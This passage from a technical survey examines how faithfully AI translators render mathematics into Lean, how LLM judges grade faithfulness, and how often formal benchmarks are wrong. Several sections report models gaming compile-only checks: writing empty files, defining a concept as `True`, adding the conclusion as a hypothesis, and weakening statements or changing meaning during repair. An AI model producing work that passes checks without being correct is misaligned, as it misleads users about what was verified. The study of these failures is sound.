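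LeanScorer combines the ratings with a Sugeno fuzzy integral, a formula for merging graded criteria. The published formula does not specify the order in which it combines the parts. On the reading that matches the accompanying description, a source with n parts, of which a match perfectly and b have minor inconsistencies, receives the following score:

- 0 if any part has a major inconsistency
- 1 if every part matches perfectly
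- 0.9 × a/n if b = 1
- (1 − 0.2b) × a/n, or 0 if this is negative, if b is 2 or more

Users choose the threshold for acceptance. When Wang and colleagues reran LeanScorer for *FormalRx*, they used 0.6. At that threshold, a statement with five parts and one minor inconsistency passes with a score of 0.72. A statement with two minor inconsistencies scores below 0.6 however many parts match. A statement therefore passes if it has no major inconsistency and at most one minor one, which is allowed only if the statement has at least three parts. Even one "minor" inconsistency can matter, since omitting a domain can make a true theorem false.

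Splitting up only the source creates another gap. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the task is to prove that a certain sequence is arithmetic, meaning that consecutive terms differ by a constant. The translator rendered the given equation and the conclusion, but also added the conclusion as a hypothesis:

```lean
(ha : ∃ d, ∀ n, a (n + 1) = a n + d)
```

A judge that only checks whether each part of the source has a counterpart in the code could give full marks to a circular theorem. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu and colleagues address this problem with a judge modelled on LeanScorer. It copies out the conditions and conclusions of the source, removes any proofs from the Lean code, grades each item, and then looks for missing or added conditions. An added condition or a weaker conclusion counts as a serious inconsistency, and one of these is enough to reject the statement.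 The other grades produce a score with a threshold of 0.6. The judge runs three times, and the statement fails if two runs find it unfaithful.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use component grades for a different purpose, which is to find the first mistake in a written proof. They translate individual steps into Lean and count Lean's verdict as evidence only if the translation is faithful. The score is

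S = √(S<sub>prem</sub> × S<sub>conc</sub>) × S<sub>hol</sub>.

Here S<sub>prem</sub> is the average grade of the premises, and S<sub>conc</sub> is the average grade of the parts of the conclusion. S<sub>hol</sub> covers five aspects of the whole statement: whether it expresses the same step, concerns the same objects and specific values, has its implication in the right direction, gives each claim the right role (assumption or conclusion), and is faithful in its syntax. If a statement has all the right parts but reverses the implication, a low S<sub>hol</sub> lowers the entire score.

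Because S is an average, it can stay high even when part of the statement is wrong. If one of four premises is missing and everything else is perfect, S is √0.75, or about 0.87, so the program also applies a threshold to critical components. When a score is too low, the program uses the checker's report, which lists the missing assumptions or changed objects, to revise the statement before compiling and checking it again. With GPT-5.4, the full system gave exactly the right answer for 81.43% of 350 olympiad proofs, compared with 72.29% for GPT-5.4 judging the proofs directly. These figures measure success at finding mistakes in proofs, so they are only indirect evidence that the faithfulness score agrees with human judgment.

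### Definitions, conventions and trained judges

A judge that works only from the name of a library definition can make the same mistake as the translator. *Aria* (2025) criticizes LeanScorer for relying too much on similar wording. Its own version, AriaScorer, retrieves the definitions of the Lean terms and adds them to the comparison. This should help with definitions that are narrower than their names suggest, such as `HasSum`.

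Other developers put the conventions in the judge's instructions. Xu and colleagues tell their judge to take into account that Lean's natural numbers include zero. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), an independent model checks each statement against a list of common translation errors, and the statement must pass both this review and a mechanical check. *Sage* (2026) separates harmful omissions from harmless ones, such as leaving out a bound that a variable's type already guarantees. Without this distinction, a judge would reject a correct statement about natural numbers for omitting the condition that they are at least zero.

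Developers can also train a model specifically to recognize faithful pairs. *FormalAlign* (2024) combines a cross-entropy loss, which trains the model to predict text, with a contrastive loss, which trains it to give matching English and formal statements similar internal representations and mismatched ones different representations. Its developers created the mismatched pairs with rules such as changing a constant or an exponent, replacing a variable's type, turning an equality into an inequality, or pairing a statement with the wrong source.

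For *FormalRx*, Wang and colleagues trained one model on errors made by such rules and another on errors that Claude had inserted. On a test set of Claude's errors, the first model detected only 5.3% of the unfaithful statements, while the second detected 83.6%. The comparison favours the second model because its training data came from the same process as the test errors. It also tests only the use of rules to make training data, not FormalAlign itself. Still, the first model's low detection rate suggests that a model trained on simple substitutions learns little about mistakes in logic.

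### Agreement between judges

Some pipelines accept a statement only if several judges do, by majority or unanimously. Suppose two judges each miss 30% of unfaithful statements. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 9%, but if they miss the same statements, the second judge catches nothing the first missed. Models from different companies should share fewer mistakes, though this isn't guaranteed. Both judges in Zhang and colleagues' *Beyond Compilation* accepted the translation with `HasSum`, as did most of the human reviewers. *AIProver* gives two frontier models the same system prompt, so an oversight in the prompt could lead both to make the same mistake. Another drawback of requiring agreement is that a faithful statement fails whenever either judge wrongly rejects it.

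### How well judges agree with people

Yu and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.92 for LeanScorer on Gaokao-Formal, their set of 488 problems from China's university entrance examination, compared with about 0.85 for an ordinary judge and about 0.65 for back-translation. *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026), a later paper on a different translation system, supports part of this result. In that study, people labelled the output of two translators on a dataset called PRIME, and LeanScorer agreed with them better than an ordinary judge that used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

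The results for *FormalRx* are less favourable. Wang and colleagues used two main test sets. FormalRx-Test has 7,030 pairs, of which 5,251 are unfaithful because Claude inserted an error. ConsistencyCheck, which Chen and colleagues compiled, contains errors that people made or overlooked in existing benchmarks. *Fyan* (2026), which uses part of ConsistencyCheck to test another judge, reports that the full set has 859 pairs, 488 from miniF2F and 371 from ProofNet. About a third are unfaithful. In the table, recall is the share of unfaithful statements that a judge rejects, and precision is the share of its rejections that are correct.

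| Judge | F1, FormalRx-Test | Precision, ConsistencyCheck | Recall, ConsistencyCheck | F1, ConsistencyCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0.855 | about 0.33 | 1 | about 0.50 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.877 | 0.816 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.688 | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.858 | 0.551 | 0.872 | 0.675 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.880 | 0.924 | 0.490 | 0.640 |
| FormalRx-8B | 0.881 | 0.548 | 0.654 | 0.596 |
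| LeanScorer (DeepSeek-V3) | see below | 0.732 | 0.491 | 0.588 |

The first row follows from the proportions of faithful and unfaithful statements in the test sets. Three quarters of the statements in FormalRx-Test are unfaithful, so a program that rejected every statement would have an F1 score of 0.855, almost as high as the best judges. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.858. The judges' precision and recall imply that DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected about 97% of the faithful statements, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected about 23% and FormalRx-8B, the trained judge, about 18%. The latter two are therefore much better judges than DeepSeek-V3.2, although their F1 scores are only slightly higher.

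LeanScorer's published F1 on FormalRx-Test is 0.632, but it cannot have been calculated on the same basis. A recall of 0.682 would mean about 3,580 correct rejections, and a precision of 0.640 would then mean about 2,010 wrong ones. The set contains only 1,779 faithful statements that could be wrongly rejected.

ConsistencyCheck is closer to actual use because nobody inserted its errors on purpose. The best judge there, GPT-5-mini, missed about a third of the unfaithful statements. FormalRx-8B lost its lead, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest Claude model in the comparison, missed half, more than its predecessor. Wang and colleagues attribute such reversals partly to how readily each model rejects statements, since the same tendency suits some mixtures of faithful and unfaithful statements better than others. LeanScorer's low ranking is not conclusive, because it used an older model than most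 of its competitors. But Vu and colleagues' entry in the FormalRx Challenge also gives some reason to doubt that more splitting is always better, since they found that judging and correcting a statement together worked better than a long series of separate stages.

Xu and colleagues compared their judge with people on 25 first drafts from each of four datasets. They deliberately included many drafts on which two judges disagreed, then weighted the results to represent the whole dataset. On miniF2F, the judge agreed with people on 97.6% of drafts and missed 2.1% of the unfaithful ones. On ProofNet, whose problems are more advanced, it agreed on 88.7% but missed 72.1% of the unfaithful ones. The ProofNet figures imply that about 12% of the weighted sample was unfaithful, so accepting every draft would have produced almost the same agreement, about 88%. The samples are small, and the results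 could somewhat overstate the judge's reliability because Xu and colleagues finalized its prompt after measuring its agreement.

People also disagree with each other. In the *FormalRx* study, pairs of experts gave the same answer in 136 of 152 cases (89.5%). In most of the 152 cases, they were checking whether a language model had inserted, labelled or located an error correctly. On whether the model had correctly judged two formal statements to be equivalent, they agreed in 35 of 38 cases. Deciding whether a statement is faithful to an English source leaves more room for interpretation, so experts could agree less often on that question.

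### The proxy-judge theory

Many systems use judges to decide when to stop revising. Xu and colleagues show that adding another check does not always make the final statements more reliable. They call each check, whether a test by the proof assistant or a verdict by a judge, a proxy, because it stands in for correctness, which nobody can test directly. In their theory, a formalization is correct if the proof assistant accepts it and it is faithful. The system returns the first candidate that passes every proxy.

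Suppose a system returns a correct candidate for a share c of problems and a wrong one for a share w. Someone adds a new check that would reject a share f of those correct candidates and accept a share m of those wrong ones. The first theorem gives bounds for w′, the new share of problems with a wrong result:

m × w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c × f.

The lower bound holds because the system still returns a wrong candidate it used to return if the new check accepts it, since all earlier candidates already failed one of the old checks. The upper bound holds because a problem can newly get a wrong result only if the new check rejects a correct candidate that the system used to return. The system then continues and may stop at a wrong candidate. If c is 70%, w is 10%, f is 5% and m is 40%, the new share of wrong results is between 4% and 13.5%. A check that never rejects correct candidates cannot increase w.

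A second theorem concerns correct first drafts that become wrong during revision. A draft that passes every check is returned unchanged, so only drafts that some check wrongly rejected are at risk. An error introduced in revision then survives for one of three reasons: no check covers that kind of change, the relevant checks miss it, or the system keeps the change because it brings the code closer to compiling, even if a judge rejects it. The third reason can't apply if the draft already compiles, because the prover's verdict can't improve.

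The first theorem assumes that adding a check leaves the candidates and verdicts unchanged. In a real revision loop they change, because the new check's objections influence the next candidate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the more general case open. The theory requires no reference statements, but f and m are defined by whether candidates are actually correct, so people still have to label a sample from the kind of problem at hand to estimate them.

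The theorem holds even when the judges' errors are correlated, because the rate m refers only to wrong candidates that have already passed the other checks and so includes any errors the judges share. But correlation can make the new check nearly useless. Xu and colleagues found that the judge that looks for missing claims overlooks 92% of the unfaithful outputs that their sentence-by-sentence judge overlooks, so it would catch about three of every 40 such outputs. Calculating m from each judge's separate error rate assumes independence and could greatly overestimate the benefit.

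In their experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote and revised the formalizations and GPT-5.4-mini judged them. When they removed the sentence-by-sentence judge, the share of wrong results on ProofNet rose from 9.0% to 15.2%. On e-SNLI, a set of everyday inferences with explanations, it went up from 10.7% to 28.0%. People also labelled 25 problems per dataset before and after revision. Revision corrected four and spoiled two on e-SNLI, and it spoiled none on ProofNet or miniF2F.

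Xu and colleagues recorded 40 predictions before removing individual checks. The results contradicted none of them, but three quarters remained undecided under their stricter standard, which requires a statistically significant change.

Except for the outputs that people labelled, these results depend on another judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to decide which statements are faithful. That model also wrote the statements, and it missed 72.1% of the unfaithful ProofNet drafts in the comparison with people. The actual share of wrong results on ProofNet could therefore be considerably higher than 9.0%.

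## How many compiling statements are unfaithful

The compile-faithfulness gap is the share of a system's translations that compile minus the share that count as faithful. Its size depends on the translator, the difficulty of the mathematics, and who judges faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues, whose study supplied the matrix group and loop examples, made the most detailed measurement. Some summaries still quote figures from the first version of their study, which differ from those in the October 2026 version.

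### 227 textbook statements

Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from textbooks, 97 of them in algebra, 63 in topology, 48 in real analysis and 19 in complex analysis. Each system had to write a Lean statement ending in `sorry`. The books contain no Lean code, so there were no reference statements. Two faithful translations of the same sentence could also look quite different.

A translation passed if it compiled and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. A grade of 9 allows a tiny mismatch, while 7 or 8 is for a translation that mostly matches the source but is, for example, noticeably weaker. Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so adding it as a second judge changed few results.

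### How the rule compares with human judgment

People checked the rule most thoroughly on the study's GPT-5.2 agent. One expert read 70 of the translations that the rule had accepted and confirmed that 67 (95.7%) were faithful. Three other reviewers, who did not see the judges' grades, read all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but failed the rule. The majority found 54 of these unfaithful and 13 faithful. The rule therefore accepts few unfaithful translations, but about a fifth of the agent's translations that it rejected were faithful.

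These two audits also give an estimate of the agent's true accuracy. The agent produced 198 compiling translations, and the rule accepted 131 of them. If 95.7% of the accepted translations and 13 of the rejected ones are faithful, the agent translated about 138 of 227 statements faithfully, or 61%. On this estimate, about 30% of the compiling translations are unfaithful, and the gap between the compilation rate and accuracy is about 26 percentage points, slightly less than the 29.5 points measured with the rule.

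For an independent test, the same three reviewers graded the output of Harmonic's system Aristotle on 60 randomly chosen statements. One output was missing, and on the other 59 the rule agreed with the majority of reviewers 54 times (91.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.6% to 96.3%). This is the study's headline figure for the rule's reliability, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because Aristotle made few mistakes. Of its translations, 53 compiled, and the reviewers considered 47 of those faithful. The six that didn't compile automatically counted as unfaithful. Accepting everything that compiled would therefore have agreed with the reviewers 53 times, only one fewer than the rule. The audits of the agent are more informative because the agent made more mistakes.

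LeanScorer, the judge that grades a statement part by part, matched the reviewers' verdicts on only 45 of the same 59 cases (76.3%). It rejected 20 translations, and the reviewers agreed with nine of those rejections. As in the *FormalRx* comparison, it ran on an older model.

The reviewers often disagreed. On Aristotle's translations, pairs of reviewers agreed in 76% to 91% of cases. All three graded 44 of the translations that the rule accepted, and they unanimously approved 32. Two of the three co-wrote the study. Lean checks later showed that the majority had approved at least three unfaithful translations, including the one with `HasSum`.

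Zhang and colleagues also used BEq, the equivalence check based on short proofs. They compared 40 of the agent's translations that the expert had confirmed with other accepted translations of the same statements, written by versions of the agent with fewer tools. Of the 183 resulting pairs, BEq proved 113 equivalent (61.7%), including 67 of the 137 in which the two translations were written differently. The other 70 pairs remain undecided. The result is evidence that the judges can recognize a faithful statement in an unfamiliar form, but the check covers only accepted translations.

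The gap depends somewhat on how strict the rule is. With thresholds from 7 to 10, the agent's gap ranged from 24.7 to 37.9 points.

### The gap by system

The table shows results for the agent and for seven systems that translated each statement in a single attempt. Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover are models trained mainly to prove theorems. StepFun-Formalizer and the two Kimina models have results for 217 statements instead of 227.

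| System | Compiled | Accepted | Gap (points) | Translation errors (points) | Share of compiling translations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 0.4 | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 3.1 | 17% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 5.1 | 32% |
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 58% |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 53% |
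| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 14.1 | 70% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 20.3 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 23.8 | 34% |

A gap can't be larger than the compile rate, so a system can have a small gap just because little of its output compiles. Kimina-Prover's gap is only 6.5 points, but the judges rejected 14 of its 24 compiling translations. The last column is a better guide to whether a compiling statement can be trusted. By that measure, the agent did better than most of the specialized models, although it had the largest gap.

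The translation-error column excludes rejections caused by judges' mistakes or faulty source statements. For the agent, it shows the 54 errors that human reviewers confirmed, or 23.8% of the 227 statements. For the other seven systems, language models reviewed the rejections instead of people. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, classified each rejection as a translation error, a judge's mistake, or the result of a faulty source statement. GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed each classification and settled disagreements about whether there was a translation error.

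Zhang and colleagues first tried this procedure on 69 rejected translations that people had already labelled. It found 47 of the 57 that the majority considered unfaithful (82.5%). It also reported errors in four of the 12 that the majority considered faithful, and checks in Lean confirmed that two of those four were wrong. Of the seven other systems' 145 rejections, the procedure classified 132 as translation errors. Many were obvious, such as tautologies, contradictory hypotheses, or the word `True` in place of a definition.

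### The effect of compiler feedback

The GPT-5.2 agent could use library search, compiler feedback, and a first draft from Herald. To separate the effects of these three tools, Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with all eight combinations on all 227 statements. The table shows how many translations compiled and how many the rule accepted.

| Other tools | Compiled, no feedback | Accepted, no feedback | Compiled, with feedback | Accepted, with feedback |
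|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 203 | 127 |
| Drafts | 65 | 56 | 207 | 122 |
| Search | 109 | 80 | 189 | 132 |
| Drafts and search | 121 | 84 | 198 | 131 |

Feedback added an average of 112 compiling translations per row across the four rows, or 49.3 percentage points. Accepted translations rose by 27.2 points, and the other 22.1 points were translations that compiled but failed the rule. Feedback was by far the most useful tool, but it also accounts for most of the gap between compiling and accepted translations.

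This is partly because compilation acts as a crude filter. When a model handles a statement poorly, its Lean often doesn't compile, and without feedback that translation is lost. With feedback, the model can fix the compile errors without correcting the meaning. This adds translations of harder statements, where mistakes of meaning are more likely. Without tools, 83% of the compiling translations passed the rule, but only 55% of those added by feedback did.

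A repair can also change the meaning directly, since the easiest way to remove an error may be to state something else. In the loop example, the translator has to show that g is continuous along the loop and never zero to write the faithful condition, while the agent's version requires neither. The final code does not show whether the agent arrived at this version by repairing an earlier one, but an agent trying to remove errors has a reason to prefer it.

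The agent's program also encouraged early stopping. A run ended as soon as Lean accepted a draft, even if another round would have improved it. The prompt included an instruction to check for faithfulness before finishing, but the program did not enforce it.

The experiment does not show how much of the 22.1 points comes from harder statements and how much from repairs that changed the meaning. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean step by step, provides more direct evidence that repairs can change the meaning. Experts found that it had translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully (1.7%), compared with 22 of 117 incorrect steps (18.8%). One main cause was its repair loop, which fixed the student's mistake in some steps that could not compile otherwise, although the model was prompted to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. The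 other main cause was that the system translated vague or trivial steps into stronger claims than the student had made.

In the first run of the pipeline in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), compiling was the only requirement, and all five formalizations were empty files, which Lean accepts because they contain no errors. After the developers required at least one substantive declaration, the model defined a congruent number, a concept from number theory, as `True`. Each new safeguard let another kind of failure through. The paper leaves open what share of formalizations are unfaithful, a question that requires blinded human audits.

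The other two tools had smaller effects. Search raised the share of accepted translations by 8.5 points on average, with most of the gain coming when the agent had no feedback. When the agent had feedback, adding search reduced the gap by 8.1 points but did not measurably increase the number of accepted translations. Drafts from Herald slightly raised the compile rate and the gap but did not measurably improve faithfulness. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of GPT-5.2, the agent with all three tools had 64.8% of its translations accepted and a gap of only 11.0 points, so compiler feedback does not always produce a large gap.

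A long run is a warning sign. Among runs with feedback, the rule accepted 82.9% of those that finished in one or two steps, but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24 steps. Some of this decline comes from runs that reached the 24-step limit without producing anything that compiled.

### The signal-coverage matrix

If researchers count only the translations that compile, they can't tell whether feedback fixed the syntax of a good translation or turned a misunderstanding into valid code. In *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, Dai, Yan and Lin (2026) therefore sorted every translation by whether it compiled and whether it was equivalent to the reference statement. A translation that did not compile counted as equivalent if it would be equivalent once someone fixed the code. Claude Opus 4.7 made every equivalence judgment, with no human labels.

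One study tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on 186 problems from a corrected version of ProofNet, first with a single attempt and then with up to three rounds of compiler feedback.

| | Single attempt | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles and is equivalent | 95 | 131 |
| Compiles but is not equivalent | 16 | 10 |
| Does not compile but is otherwise equivalent | 61 | 41 |
| Does not compile and is not equivalent | 14 | 4 |

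Most of the translations that failed to compile at first had the right meaning. Of the 75 that failed, 30 compiled in the run with feedback. Opus rated 25 of these (83%) equivalent to the reference and the other five not equivalent. In this experiment, repair mostly fixed the code without changing the claim. The compile rate rose from 59.7% to 75.8%, while the number of compiling translations with the wrong meaning fell.

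However, feedback can't explain all of the improvement. Of the 16 translations that originally compiled with the wrong meaning, 14 became correct in the run with feedback. A draft that compiles produces no error message, so the second run must have started from different drafts or the judge must have given inconsistent verdicts. Three other translations went from correct to incorrect. Together, these changes account for a net 11 of the 36 additional successes, leaving 25 that feedback could have caused.

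Dai and colleagues tried two other ways of using the compiler. One generated four candidates and kept the first that compiled. The other had the model write the objects, hypotheses and conclusion in a structured format, which a simple program turned into Lean. They succeeded 131 and 129 times, almost the same as ordinary feedback. Each of the three methods rescued 23 of the 61 translations that had the right meaning but did not compile. Many of the translations that no method rescued used plausible but nonexistent library names, and an error message doesn't supply the correct name.

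The apparent benefit of feedback also depends on the judge. A second measure, GTED, compares the structure of two Lean statements and counts them as equivalent if they are similar enough. By this measure, the share of translations that compiled and were faithful was 44.1% both with and without feedback. By Opus's verdicts, it was 51.1% without feedback and 70.4% with it. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to models restructuring statements to satisfy Lean, which changes their form but not their meaning. One pair of statements that used different notations for the same type of function had a GTED similarity of only 0.143. This is a good reason to trust Opus more than GTED here, but no Lean expert checked Opus's verdicts.

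### Stronger translators and an older judge

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on the 227 textbook statements, with one attempt per statement and no tools. Astra's translations compiled 94.3% of the time and Opus's 96.0%, both higher than the rate for the GPT-5.2 agent with all its tools. GPT-5.2 was the only judge because Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer available. It accepted 83.3% of the translations from each new model, compared with 20.7% of its own single-attempt translations.

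This left gaps of 11.0 and 12.8 points, but most of the rejections appear to have been wrong. The review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found a translation error in only one of Astra's 25 rejected translations and three of Opus's 29. It attributed 32 of the other 50 rejections to the judge, 11 to defective source statements, and seven to one or the other. GPT-5.2 often rejected correct translations because they were written in an unusual way. In ten cases, it rejected a translation from one model after accepting an essentially identical one from the other. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine of these pairs. One pair was identical character for character but received grades of 10 and 2.

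A judge can be right about most rejections for a weak translator and wrong about most for a strong one without changing at all. Suppose that a share e of a system's compiling translations is unfaithful. The judge accepts a share m of the unfaithful ones and rejects a share f of the faithful ones. Out of N compiling translations, it rejects e(1 − m)N that are unfaithful and (1 − e)fN that are faithful. The share of rejections that are real errors is therefore

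e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations (f) and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones (m). If 30% of 1,000 compiling translations are unfaithful, the judge rejects 270 of the 300 unfaithful translations and 70 of the 700 faithful ones, so 270 of its 340 rejections (79%) are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, it rejects nine of the 10 unfaithful translations and 99 of the 990 faithful ones, so nine of its 108 rejections (8%) are correct. Fewer than half of the rejections are correct when the unfaithful share of compiling translations (e) is below f/(1 − m + f), which is 10% in this example.

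The same calculation shows why the measured gap exaggerates the errors of a strong translator. When the true error rate is 30%, this judge rejects a similar 34% of the compiling translations, but when it is 1%, the judge still rejects 10.8%. The rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of a strong translator's errors unless f is known precisely. GPT-5.2 rejected 11.7% of Astra's compiling translations. If m is 10%, about 2% of the translations would be unfaithful with f at 10%, but about 8% with f at 5%.

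The acceptance rates would still rank systems correctly if f and m were the same for every system, but f and m may differ. Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.2 rejected 7.9% of the agent's translations that were free of translation errors. By the review's labels, it rejected at least 11.3% of Astra's and 12.1% of Opus's. A model that tends to write unusual but correct formulations would rank lower than it should.

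Attempts to improve the judge did not help much. GPT-5.2 graded each rejected translation five more times, and 37 of the 50 rejections that involved no translation error still stood, so most of these mistakes were not due to chance. *Aria* proposed showing a judge the library definitions that a statement uses. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 16 translations that the judges had rejected but reviewers considered faithful, and GPT-5.2 accepted the same eight with and without the definitions.

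These results suggest that the newer models make far fewer errors on textbook statements, but they don't establish an error rate, because no one reviewed the 189 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from each model. In the audit of the agent, three of 70 accepted translations were unfaithful. At that rate, each new model would have about eight errors among its accepted translations, more than the review found among the rejected ones. The rate is probably lower for a better translator.

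The review was not fully independent. Claude Opus 5.5 did the first stage, so it assessed its own translations. GPT-6.1 Sol, which settled disagreements, comes from the same company as GPT-6 Astra. Counting every translation in which either reviewer saw an error raises the total from four to eight. The review had earlier missed about one in six of the errors that people found.

The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training. The books contain no Lean to copy, but familiarity with the material could still have helped the models. Without the 18 defective statements, the measured gaps fall to 7.2 points for Astra and 9.6 for Opus.

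### More advanced mathematics

The gap is much larger for advanced mathematics, at least with models from before GPT-6 Astra. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 178 theorems from postgraduate courses and research. Systems had to write a formal statement and a proof, often with new definitions. Two mathematicians independently examined the output of agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-235B, and discussed any disagreements. They considered only 43 of the 242 outputs that compiled (17.8%) faithful.

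On ProofNet, by contrast, experts considered 80% of the compiling statements faithful, even though the translator was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Statements in the advanced collection are about 1.6 times as long as ProofNet's, and their reference solutions need an average of 4.5 additional definitions or lemmas. ProofNet's reference solutions need none, so translators have fewer chances to make mistakes.

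Han and colleagues also developed an automatic test. For each theorem T, they prepared a set of simpler consequences, called shadows, that together imply T. If T says that A implies both B and C, the shadows could be "A implies B" and "A implies C". A translation passes if Lean can derive every shadow from it and derive the translation from the shadows together. Each derivation follows a proof prepared in advance, which leaves less room for irrelevant proofs than an open-ended search. The test accepted 40 of the 43 faithful outputs and none of the others.

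Language models were much less reliable at judging faithfulness on these problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each judged every output three times, and the majority of the nine votes decided. Only 17 of the 242 outputs passed, and the mathematicians considered just four of those faithful. The models missed the other 39 of the 43 faithful outputs, and their approval was only slightly better evidence of faithfulness than compilation.

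Search and compiler tools raised the compile rate of the strongest system tested, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, from 20.2% to 61.8%, but the share of its outputs that passed the shadow test rose only from 2.8% to 11.2%. About a fifth of the additional compiling outputs were therefore faithful, compared with 55% for compiler feedback on the textbook statements and 83% on ProofNet. The studies used different models and different tests of faithfulness, but the results fit the idea that repair is most likely to produce the wrong statement when the model has trouble with the mathematics.

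With the tools, Claude Opus 4.8 produced 110 compiling outputs, of which 20 passed the shadow test in both directions and 65 failed in both. Another 20 followed from the shadows but did not imply all of them, which is typical of a statement that is too weak. The other five implied all the shadows but did not follow from them, as a statement that is too strong would. The too-weak pattern may have been more common because the system had to prove whatever it stated, and weaker statements are usually easier to prove.

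*MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller models on material from 103 graduate textbooks. For theorems, examples and exercises, 19.0% of the statements from ReForm's 8-billion-parameter model compiled, and the judge considered 48.4% of those faithful. Statements from a 7-billion-parameter Kimina model compiled more often (27.3%), but the judge accepted only 8.4% of those that compiled. Ranking by compile rate would put the Kimina model first, although ReForm produced about four times as many statements that passed both tests.

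The judge in this comparison was a model from *CriticLean*. Patel and colleagues checked its verdicts against human labels on 200 items from their collection and found agreement on 75% of statements and 80% of definitions, which is too low for precise estimates. The comparison may also favour ReForm, because a *CriticLean* judge supplied some of the rewards used to train it.

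## Wrong formal statements in benchmarks and problem collections

People also write unfaithful formal statements, and reviewers approve them. Researchers test provers and translators on collections of human-written statements, so errors in a collection distort the scores. If the formal statement of an open problem is wrong, someone may claim to have solved the problem after solving a different one.

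### ProofNet and miniF2F

ProofNet pairs 371 undergraduate exercises with formal versions written for Lean 3. Two Lean 4 ports kept those formal statements almost unchanged. Poiroux and colleagues examined the ports and found formalization mistakes in 118 entries (31.8%). They corrected the Lean statements, left the English text unchanged, and released the result as ProofNet#.

When a program scores translations against the uncorrected references, a perfect translator would match only about 68% of them, and one trained on the benchmark could score higher by reproducing its mistakes. Human graders who compare a translation with the English statement avoid this problem.

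Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all 488 competition problems in miniF2F and changed more than 300 of the Lean statements. Sixteen had been unprovable, for instance because of missing brackets or a wrong library function. Another 169 were easier than the original problems. Some left out part of the question, while others added a helpful assumption or covered only non-negative numbers.

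They released two revisions. In the simpler one, the English and Lean versions match, but many problems still include the answer. In the competition version, the prover often has to find the answer itself or pick it from a list. All five provers they tested did worse on both revisions than on the original. The best, Goedel-V2, solved 82.0% of the original test problems, 74.2% in the simpler revision and 72.5% in the competition version. The table shows how many test problems two of the provers solved before and after the simpler revision.

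| Test problems | Number | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, before | After | Goedel-V2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originally unprovable | 13 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Originally simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 | 37 | 33 |
| Originally excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 | 42 | 36 |
| All others | 146 | 106 | 105 | 121 | 104 |
| Total | 244 | 179 | 166 | 200 | 181 |

The last two rows follow from the published percentages, assuming the groups do not overlap. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the revision made five more problems solvable in practice, but the model no longer solved 17 that had been too easy. These changes explain nearly all of its decline. The same groups account for only two of the 19 problems that Goedel-V2 lost. The other 17 must be due to other corrections or variation between runs.

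Ospanov and colleagues also tested the whole process, from the English problem to a finished proof. Goedel-V2 proved 77.5% of the original test problems after Kimina-Autoformalizer translated them. The score fell to 49.2% when proofs of excessively simplified versions received no credit. People judged 90.6% of the translations faithful, so mistranslation can explain at most about nine points of this 28-point difference. The rest presumably comes from the benchmark's English versions, some of which differed from the competition problems. The two scores were much closer on the simpler revision, at 74.2% and 69.7%.

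### Audits of other benchmarks

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, including ProofNet and miniF2F. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, many of them about possible division by zero or truncated subtraction. Only 398 of the warnings came with mechanical proof of a defect. Half of these were for axioms declared in ProverBench's files, and a prover could cite those axioms instead of proving anything. FormalMath, the largest collection, had 141 proven defects among its 5,560 problems.

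Such checks find only a small share of unfaithful statements. They found five proven defects in the original ProofNet, compared with the 118 faulty entries that people found in its Lean 4 ports. They also found one proven defect in ProofNet# and eight in each revision of miniF2F, three of them counterexamples. These counterexamples appear to conflict with the claim by Ospanov and colleagues that they supply a formal proof of every problem, since a provable statement has no counterexample. Either the two groups examined different files or one of them is mistaken.

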